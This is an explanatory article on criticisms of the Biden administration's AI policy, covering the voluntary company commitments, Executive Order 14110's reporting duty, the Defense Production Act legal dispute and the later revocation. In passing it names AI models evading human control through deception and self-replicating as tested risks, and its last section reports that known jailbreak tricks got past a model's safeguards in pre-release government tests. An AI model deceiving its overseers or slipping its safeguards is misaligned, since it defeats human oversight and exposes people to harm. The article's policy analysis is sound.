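# Criticisms of Joe Biden's AI policy from industry, AI-safety advocates and AI-ethics scholars

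## What the Biden administration did, and who objected

Joe Biden's administration made most of its policy on artificial intelligence (AI) between October 2022 and January 2025. Congress passed no general AI law in those years, so the White House relied on a white paper of principles, promises from companies, an executive order, a new testing institute and rules for federal agencies. Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

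Three groups criticized the policy. Industry groups, investors and Republican politicians called it overreach that would slow American companies down. AI-safety advocates thought it was too weak. Their main concern is frontier risk, meaning possible severe harm from the most capable AI models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of human control. AI-ethics scholars objected that the policy focused too much on those hypothetical dangers and too little on present harms, meaning the discrimination, wrongful arrests, surveillance and poor treatment of workers that AI systems already cause.

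Much of the disagreement concerns whom each measure bound. A company may face a legal penalty for ignoring a duty imposed under a statute, but not for breaking a promise to the White House. Rules for how federal agencies use AI affect private firms only indirectly, when they sell to the government. Biden used all three kinds of measure, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

### Principles and promises

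The earliest measure was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released on 4 October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It lists five protections that everyone in America should be entitled to: safe and effective systems, freedom from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system is used, and the option of a human alternative. The Blueprint focused on harms that were already occurring. In the accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key Actions to Advance Tech Accountability* (2022), the White House cited tools that had falsely accused students of cheating, wrongly denied benefits to older people in need of health care, and led to arrests of people for crimes they did not commit.

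According to the legal disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About This Document*, the Blueprint is a nonbinding white paper that "does not constitute U.S. government policy" and does not require the public or federal agencies to comply with it.

In July 2023 the White House turned to the companies themselves. Seven of them made a set of voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), consists of eight promises. The companies would

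- subject new models to red-team testing, that is, deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm, by their own staff and by outsiders;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine what it does, against theft;
- reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance by watermarking;
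- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The testing promise covered biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, a model's use of tools, its ability to copy itself, and bias and discrimination. The commitments therefore went beyond frontier risk, even though most of the companies that signed them were building frontier models.

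A scope clause narrowed the companies' promises a good deal. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, and the clause expressly excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. The companies had therefore promised no new tests or reports for these systems, which the public was already using.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The scope clause was changed in their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), to cover models more powerful than the signing company's own current best. The change made sense for firms that were not at the industry's frontier and might otherwise have promised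 almost nothing. Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

The July 2023 text describes the companies' promises as "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. Some of the promises involved outside scrutiny, but Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

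### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It covered security, competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and diplomacy. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and most of this one required departments to write guidance, run pilot projects or produce reports by a deadline. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classes the order as applying primarily to the government, not the private sector.

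Most of Biden's executive order on AI consisted of instructions to federal agencies, though these could lead to rules for companies. Section 4.3, for example, directed officials to take steps toward making AI security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure such as power and water. The part that applied directly to companies was section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 law that lets the president direct, fund and collect information from industry for national defense. Presidents have invoked it routinely, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, and Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to restrict medical exports and increase production of the most needed supplies. One of the main legal arguments over the order was whether the DPA also allowed Biden to demand reports on AI models.

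### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from two groups.

The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers inside a model) and could be used in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. These tasks included making it easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the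 definition if it had safeguards that stopped ordinary users from reaching these abilities.

These companies had to report, on an ongoing basis,

- their current and planned training of such models, with the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they were protecting them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives.

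The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had not yet written it. In the meantime, companies that had run tests on any of four subjects had to hand over the results: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

The second group was anyone, including individuals, who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power.

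A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply before a model exists, so the order added thresholds that a developer could check in advance. The Commerce Department could replace these provisional thresholds.

| What triggered a report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | more than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | more than 10^23 operations in training |
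| A computing cluster | a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center with networking of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The usual estimate of how many a language model needs is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where tokens are the fragments of words on which it trains. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and another four to work out how the parameters should change. Take a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in July 2024:

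6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

The model's training run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations was 38% of the general threshold, so it would not have triggered a report by this test. A model of the same size would have needed about 41 trillion tokens of training data to reach the threshold. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, and a training run of 3.8 × 10^25 operations would have been 380 times that threshold.

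The cluster threshold was consistent with the general threshold for models. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Actual training runs would take longer because they fall well short of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, but any site above the cluster threshold was capable of producing a reportable model.

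Section 4.2 did not create a licensing system. It did not require models to be approved or to meet any standard, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a release. A company whose model did badly in testing had to report the results, but the section did not prevent it from releasing the model. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had separately proposed a new agency with the authority to license developers of generative AI, Roll Call reported.

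Biden described the duty as stronger than the order's text made it. According to the White House's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he promised at the signing to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and spoke of "rigorous independent test results". The text does not require independent testers or make release conditional on any proof. Someone who relied on the speech could reasonably have thought the order created a licensing scheme.

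The order did not turn the voluntary commitments into law, although Roll Call described it as codifying them. Section 4.2 overlaps mostly with the commitments on red-team testing and the security of model weights, and even there it required companies only to report. Watermarking, rewards for finding flaws and public reports on models stayed voluntary.

Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. This provision relied on emergency economic powers, not the DPA.

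### The institute and the agencies

Two days after the signing, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's department announced the US AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain. NIST (2023), which housed the institute, described its work as measurement, which included developing ways to test advanced models, writing guidance and running a consortium open to outside organisations. The institute depended on cooperation, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda agreeing to give it access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

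The administration was willing to be strict with federal agencies. On 28 March 2024, Shalanda Young, director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024). It covered only agencies' own use of AI and excluded national security systems. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put safeguards around any AI that could affect people's rights or safety. If they could not, they had to stop using it unless their leadership justified an exception, according to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces OMB Policy to Advance Governance* (2024).

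By whom they bound, then, the measures sort as follows.

| Measure | Whom it bound | How |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) | No one | Statement of principles |
| Voluntary commitments (2023–24) | 16 companies | By promise |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Developers of very large models and holders of very large clusters | By law, through the DPA |
| Executive Order 14110, most other parts (2023) | Federal agencies | By presidential instruction |
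| US AI Safety Institute agreements (2024) | Anthropic and OpenAI | By promise |
| OMB memo M-24-10 (2024) | Federal agencies | By binding rules |

### Revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), as one of 78 orders and memoranda listed there. The preamble condemns diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gives no reason specific to AI. The revocation immediately removed the basis for the reporting duty. Trump also told two senior advisers to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders, and three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

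M-24-10 stayed in place until April 2025, when OMB replaced it with a memo reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memo pushes agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps chief AI officers, public inventories and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The companies' promises had never depended on Biden's order. Trump has since returned to the security of advanced models with Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to coordinate on assessing how such models might be used in cyberattack and defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

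### First reactions from industry

Companies and their trade associations disagreed about the October 2023 order. IBM, which had signed the voluntary commitments the month before, welcomed it. So did TechNet, a trade group whose president, Linda Moore, told Axios that it would "strengthen America's AI leadership". NetChoice, another trade group, called it an "AI red tape wish list" that would stifle new companies and greatly expand federal power. Google, Meta and Amazon belong to NetChoice, but Axios noted that they also belonged to groups that had praised the order, so an association's statement is poor evidence of what any one member thought. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said the company was reviewing the order and was confident its existing practices would align with it.

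The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) was "pleased with much" of the order, particularly the call for a federal privacy law and the support for AI research. But it thought the requirements on private companies were poorly matched to the national-security risks they were meant to address and would impede innovation. It also disliked the order's attention to competition in AI markets.

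The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, called the order a step toward a sound framework but raised two objections in its *AI EO Timeline* (2023). First, it argued that short, overlapping deadlines would leave too little time for outside comment and produce ill-informed rules. The White House later said agencies had completed every task due within 270 days on schedule, but that does not show whether they listened properly to outside comment. Second, the Chamber warned that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should not treat the order as "a license to do as they please". The order did not require either regulator to do anything. It excludes independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency", and where it addresses them, for instance on critical infrastructure, it only encourages them to act.

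## The charge of overreach from industry, investors and Republicans

Critics who accused Biden of overreach made three claims. Republican officials and free-market lawyers argued that the Defense Production Act gave him no authority for the reporting duty in section 4.2. Trade groups and Senator Ted Cruz predicted that the policy would slow innovation, and some critics added that it would protect large companies from smaller competitors. The investor Marc Andreessen alleged that officials had told him in private meetings not to fund AI startups at all, a claim that rests mostly on what people remember of those meetings.

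### Whether the DPA authorized section 4.2

Both sides argued the legal question at a House subcommittee hearing on 21 March 2024 (House Oversight Committee, *White House Overreach on AI*, transcript, 2024). Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, called the use of the Defense Production Act "quite frankly, illegal".

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission who now works at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology nonprofit, gave the most detailed version of the argument. His written testimony, *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (Chilson, 2024), and his oral statement together run roughly as follows:

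1. The DPA guards against one danger, that American industry will be unable to supply what national defense and disaster recovery need.
2. AI was in no such danger. The United States led the world in it, and Biden's own order described AI capabilities as advancing at "rapid speed".
3. Reports to the Commerce Department would not increase the supply of AI in any case. They would produce only paperwork.

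Chilson added that the DPA is an emergency law, that the order named no emergency and set no end date, and that slow action by Congress does not entitle a president to legislate. Twenty state attorneys general had made a similar argument in a February 2024 letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. In a passage quoted at the hearing, they wrote that the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything".

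The order does not specify which part of the DPA it relies on, but Chilson accepted that it was most likely section 705, which weakens the argument about supply. Under section 705 of the U.S. Congress's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as amended, the president may obtain information and require reports from any person "as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the act. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. It does not require a shortage, unlike the loan guarantees in Title III, which exist to reduce "current or projected shortfalls". So under section 705 it may not matter much that AI was plentiful, or that a report does not create more of it.

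The argument about emergencies has a similar problem, because Congress said in the act's statement of policy that agencies responsible for defense purchasing should "continuously assess" industry's capability under "both peacetime and emergency conditions".

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (July 2024) is the closest thing to an independent legal defense of the order. The memo calls the objections about production and emergency "legally dubious". The institute is not neutral on the policy, since the memo describes wise regulation of frontier models as a national security imperative. But the memo also concedes to critics that the Commerce Department has mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, and that an indefinite peacetime reporting duty was unusual enough to raise "potentially troubling issues relating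 to executive overreach". In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had objected even to the ordinary surveys as an intrusion on private business.

Ashley Mehra, then a law student at Yale, made a better argument in *Executive Orders on AI* (2025). Mehra granted that the language of section 705 is broad, but pointed out that the information must help administer the act, which concerns "national defense". Congress defined that term to cover military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure, emergency preparedness and a few other areas. Mehra relied on a federal appeals court's decision in *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* to argue that a president must show a clear link between an order and the purposes of the statute behind it. Mehra thought Biden's order rested on vague worries about ethics, bias and transparency.

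That reading fits the order's opening sections better than section 4.2, which was aimed at dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The DPA's definition of homeland security includes preventing terrorist attacks and reducing vulnerability to them, so those dangers are not hard to link to the act, though it is debatable whether the link is close enough. The government can learn what it can buy from a survey of how many shells a factory can make, but not from the results of a safety test, and a court might have wanted to know which DPA program those results would help to run.

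Mehra also cited two constitutional doctrines. The first came from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Mehra concluded that courts will not automatically accept a president's view of his own powers. That is true, but Truman had no statute to support the seizure, whereas Biden could at least cite one for his order. Under the second, the major questions doctrine, judges hesitate to read a vast power into a statute unless Congress clearly granted it. Mehra acknowledged that courts had traditionally applied this doctrine to agency regulations, and had no dollar figure for the order's costs. The doctrine seems unlikely to cover a reporting requirement that applied to only a few very large developers.

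The order's defenders at the hearing mostly gave a political answer. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said the administration had turned to the DPA "in absence of congressional action". Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, said that none of the 28 AI bills Chilson had mentioned had become law, and that when one branch fails to act on something urgent, another must. William Timmons, a Republican, agreed that Congress was too slow but said this did not give the president a right to legislate. Timmons was correct on the law, because inaction by Congress may explain why Biden used an old statute but does not expand what the statute permits.

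Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was no more precise when Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked her in June 2024 how a law meant for wartime supply chains could apply to companies outside the defense supply chain. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), she said that national defense today was "not tanks and missiles" but technology such as AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones. The foundation, which opposed the order, quoted only part of the exchange. In that part, Raimondo explained why AI matters to defense but did not cite section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which was the better argument.

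No court settled the matter. Nobody had sued by July 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and Mehra still treated court review as hypothetical in the month Trump revoked the order. The text of section 705 seems to favor Biden against the simple claim that the DPA covers only production, but a challenger would have had a real case on the link to national defense.

### What the critics said the order required

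Several witnesses and members of Congress described a much harsher measure than the one Biden signed.

| Description at the hearing | What the measures provided |
|---|---|
| Companies share their secrets "on a daily basis" (Mace) | Reports "on an ongoing basis"; the Commerce Department later proposed quarterly ones |
| Developers "submit to government-run red teaming" (Jennifer Huddleston, Cato Institute) | Companies report test results; NIST writes the guidance for the tests |
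| Developers report if they are "even considering" new AI systems (Mace) | The duty covers only potential dual-use foundation models, above a computing threshold |
| AI services are "guilty until proven innocent" (Adam Thierer, R Street Institute) | No company needs approval to train or release a model |

The Commerce Department proposed the quarterly schedule in a September 2024 rule, as the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. Mace could not have known about it in March, but the order's word, "ongoing," did not mean "daily" then either, and Mace used "ongoing" later in the same hearing.

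Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether any government had used the DPA to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. Thierer and Chilson both said they knew of no earlier case. Yet Chilson's written testimony for the same hearing describes how section 705 is customarily used to survey industry. Those surveys extract information, though Chilson could fairly say that they help the government decide where to expand production. The Commerce Department had already surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

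Timmons asked who would go to jail if a company refused to report, and none of the witnesses could say. Under section 705, a person who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Although the reporting requirement was mild, it carried criminal penalties, which is a good reason to want its legal basis to be sound.

### Innovation and the advantage of large firms

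The attorneys general shared the trade group NetChoice's fear that the order would hurt new companies, and thought it would "further entrench large incumbents". The duty in section 4.2 would have this effect only if it imposed costs on small firms or firms hoping to grow.

Hardly any small firm could have reached the threshold. An analysis by a law firm, Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, puts the top speed of Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Dividing the general threshold for models by that speed gives

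10^26 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 5.05 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 14 million chip-hours

At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that is $28 million for a single training run, before staff, data or experiments. At realistic chip speeds, the cost would be several times higher. The threshold for computing clusters is about 50,000 such chips. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of companies that would have to report. Chilson believed that no existing model had reached the reporting threshold when Biden signed the order.

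The critics did not estimate the cost of compliance. Mehra expected companies to need specialized staff and thought that releases might be delayed, although section 4.2 did not require any delay. Under the proposed rule, companies would notify the department of their plans for the next six months and then answer follow-up questions, according to another law firm's summary, Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. This could have been a nuisance, but it seems unlikely to have stopped a $100 million training run.

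Chilson nonetheless warned that some companies might keep their models under the threshold to avoid reporting. That would make sense if they feared leaks more than paperwork, and the fear was reasonable. Mace pointed out that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before, and cited a warning from John Villasenor of Brookings that the reports would amount to a target list for foreign spies. Section 705 makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information, but that does not stop hackers. The risk of a leak seems the most serious of the problems the critics described.

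The thresholds could also have changed. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) noted that agencies had discretion over the technical conditions and might extend the reporting duty to more models. Even a fixed threshold would have covered more companies as computing became cheaper.

The rest of the order was more worrying for smaller firms. Chilson counted 136 tasks for agencies, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations. He thought the order's general definition of AI was broad enough to include insurance models and financial software from the 1980s. Guidance is voluntary in principle, but the Federal Trade Commission has treated departures from recognized best practice as evidence of unfair conduct, and courts could adopt NIST's standards when deciding whether a company was negligent. Startups often can't afford the lawyers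 that a large company can hire to follow all this. Trump revoked the order before most of those effects could have appeared, so the prediction was never properly tested.

In a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in March 2024, Cruz and the former senator Phil Gramm contrasted Biden's approach with the light regulation of the internet in the Clinton years, which they credited for America's lead online. Thierer made the same comparison at the hearing and said that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies were American. Huddleston agreed with the comparison but acknowledged that "many other factors" lay behind Europe's weaker record. Requiring quarterly reports from a few giant companies is also much lighter regulation than Europe's. Cruz had a stronger case in January 2025, when he attacked a new Commerce Department rule limiting exports of advanced AI chips as harmful to American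 industry, because that rule restricted what companies could sell.

AI companies took in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order, according to Mehra's brief. Mehra used the figure to show that AI was not in short supply. It also shows no sign that the order held the industry back, though it doesn't show how much faster the industry might have grown without the order.

### Andreessen's account of the May 2024 meetings

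Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more dramatic allegation on Bari Weiss's podcast in December 2024. He said Biden officials had told him in meetings in May 2024 that the government intended to control AI through two or three large companies and that he should not fund AI startups.

Others have not corroborated Andreessen's account, either the officials' exact words or the suggestion that they were describing a policy. Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI would presumably have been one of the favored few, contradicts him about the administration's position. Ben Buchanan, formerly Biden's White House adviser on AI, did not confirm the story when the journalist Ezra Klein asked about it in 2025. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to Trump, revived the claim in March 2026, but the main evidence for it is still Andreessen's memory.

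The administration's order does not look like an attempt to close the industry to startups. Section 4.2 put no limits on investment and spared companies too small to train enormous models. Another section encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to protect competition in AI. An official could still have made a careless or overbearing remark in a private meeting. The official may also have been predicting that the cost of training would leave only a few companies at the frontier, which an investor could easily have heard as a threat.

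### Trump's interventions in 2026

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. According to an analysis in Lawfare, he probably had in mind Title I, which lets a president compel companies to accept and prioritize government orders. The analysis called this "an enormous escalation" from Biden's request for information. It added that Biden's precedent made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all, though it did not make every demand lawful. Mace and Thierer had warned in 2024 that using the DPA on technology companies once would invite further uses. Their warning holds up fairly well, even if Hegseth's threat did not depend on section 705.

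Congress has shown less concern about the power to demand information. In April 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would confine the priority powers in Title I to declared emergencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would keep the president's broad power to collect information but bar its use to obtain sensitive personal data. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing from $10,000 to $100,000. Members of both parties therefore supported keeping the power behind Biden's reporting duty, though a committee vote in 2026 cannot settle what section 705 allowed in 2023.

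In April, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing", according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought too long, CIO Dive reported. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but criticized Trump for revoking a Biden order that did some of the same things, The Record reported.

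The administration also restricted some Anthropic and OpenAI models case by case. NetChoice worried about the precedent, and some executives told Politico that the restrictions were worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint is understandable because, unlike a reporting duty with published thresholds, a restriction on a single model affects the release itself, and a company cannot plan for it.

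An administration that had scrapped the reporting duty sought similar information once a model alarmed it, which weakens the idea that Biden's interest in testing the largest models was eccentric or peculiar to Democrats. The comparison also suggests that companies can face government intervention even without a general rule. But it does not show whether section 4.2 was lawful or what it would have cost. Nor do we know whether Biden's officials would have required only reports if Mythos had arrived while they were in office.

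## The charge that voluntary measures were too weak

Biden asked the leading AI companies for voluntary commitments, and the main legal duty he imposed on them was reporting. Safety advocates wanted a law that could stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, which neither measure could do.

### The argument for testing by law

Max Tegmark made this case to a Senate forum on 24 October 2023, six days before Biden signed the order. Tegmark, an MIT physicist, was then president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. His *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) argued that competition for investment and profit drives companies to build the most powerful systems they can, at the expense of safety. Some of the resulting harm would be permanent, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published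 them, and Tegmark thought that a system beyond human control could even wipe out humanity. He wanted developers to pass independent audits and obtain a license before deployment, with the burden of proof on them.

Tegmark's argument can be extended to the White House promises, although he did not discuss them. A promise without a penalty doesn't change companies' incentives, because a company that delays a model for more testing can still lose customers to a rival that doesn't.

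Companies also have commercial reasons to be careful, since a harmful product brings lawsuits and drives customers away. But those reasons are weakest for the disasters that worry safety advocates, because the damage could exceed what a company could pay and would fall mostly on people who were never its customers.

Licensing is harder to justify from these premises. A regulator can sensibly refuse a license only if it has tests that distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and in 2023 there were no agreed tests. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) noted that the companies' testing promise specified no common tests or benchmarks.

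Some advocates accepted that binding rules would have to come later. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described one such plan in *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. Outside experts would write safety standards, governments would identify who was training the most powerful models, and officials would then enforce the standards, first through voluntary commitments and later by law. Judged by that plan, Biden's measures were reasonable but incomplete.

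### What advocates said about Biden's measures

Most reactions from safety advocates combined praise with a demand for more. In its statement *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety "strongly" supported the July 2023 promises and hoped they would lead to "binding and detailed commitments". Its newsletter called the promises timely and technically well informed but found a large gap, because the companies had promised to look for dangerous abilities but had not committed to any particular response if they found them, or to holding back a model that crossed some "red line".

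The promises also did not stop companies from publishing their models' weights. The Center for AI Safety noted that Meta released Llama 2 the same month, and that within a week someone had put an "uncensored" version online.

The national-security think tank CNAS (2023) credited the administration with a flurry of activity but regretted that it consisted "mostly" of "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks". After Biden signed his executive order on AI in October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected responses in *Reactions to the Executive Order* and described the mood among people worried about AI as "cautious optimism". He thought the order's reporting requirements were very mild.

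The Future of Life Institute went further than most critics. In March 2023 it had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and none of Biden's measures included a pause. The day after Tegmark's statement, the institute and the youth group Encode Justice asked congressional leaders for a licensing law in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023). Tegmark made his recommendations too early to be judging the order, but they can be used to see how much of what he wanted Biden delivered.

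| Tegmark's recommendation | Closest measure under Biden |
|---|---|
| Independent audits and a license before deployment | Developers report the results of their own tests; no license |
| Registration of large training runs and large purchases or leases of computing hardware | Section 4.2 reports on planned training runs and large clusters |
| Mandatory cybersecurity standards for developers | A promise to protect weights, and a duty to report how |
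| A federal authority to regulate general-purpose AI | The US AI Safety Institute, which tested models by agreement |
| Liability for harm caused by advanced systems | None |

Biden came closest on registration. On the other points he offered a weaker substitute or nothing.

The objection was evidently not partisan, since Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, also raised it about Trump's voluntary testing scheme in June 2026. In *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), he called Trump's order "an important step in the right direction" but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

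### Which promises anyone could check

Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, defended the July promises in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), but admitted that it was easy to call them "too weak, too vague, and too late." Some were much vaguer than others. An outsider can find out whether a company pays people who report flaws in its AI systems, or whether it has published the safety tests for a new model. A promise to set up a program to detect insider threats is just as concrete, but a company can keep the evidence to itself. It is hard to say what would break a promise to "work toward" sharing information or to "empower" safety teams.

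The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a public promise may have some legal force even when the White House cannot enforce it. But the commission would have to show that the company had said something false or misleading, which is difficult with a promise as vague as "protecting children".

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of whether companies kept their promises. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the text and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed. A company earned a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024, so leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores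 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the initial disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

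| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-team testing | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The watermarking score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models automatically received full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the score for any other commitment. The red-teaming result is more worrying because only seven companies had published adequate evidence of testing by their own staff, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that their tests covered every risk named in the commitment.

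Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. They could earn up to three points, for storing weights securely, limiting who had access to them and running an insider-threat program. The study gives the average score as 17% in some places and 23% in others. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with none. The 16 companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points without Palantir's three, and 11 with them. At least ten of the companies published nothing that earned a point.

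The ten companies may still have protected their weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that at least one company met each indicator, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

High scores can also be misleading. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they would presumably have done so anyway to sell the models.

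The scores are weak evidence that companies broke their promises, and they cannot show how much the promises changed anyone's behavior. They are much better evidence that the public had no way to tell whether companies kept them. The White House had not set up a system for monitoring the commitments or publishing what companies did, which supports the advocates' complaint about enforcement even if most companies acted in good faith.

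### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government. They earned it for their August 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which improved on the July 2023 promises by letting someone outside the company run the tests.

The institute used this access to test, with its British counterpart, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. Anthropic released its model in October 2024, and the institutes published their report on it in November. They said that publicly known tricks had got past the model's built-in safeguards in most of the American tests, and that other AI systems had the same weakness. The agreement would not have let the institute block the release if it had been dangerous, though nobody showed that it was.

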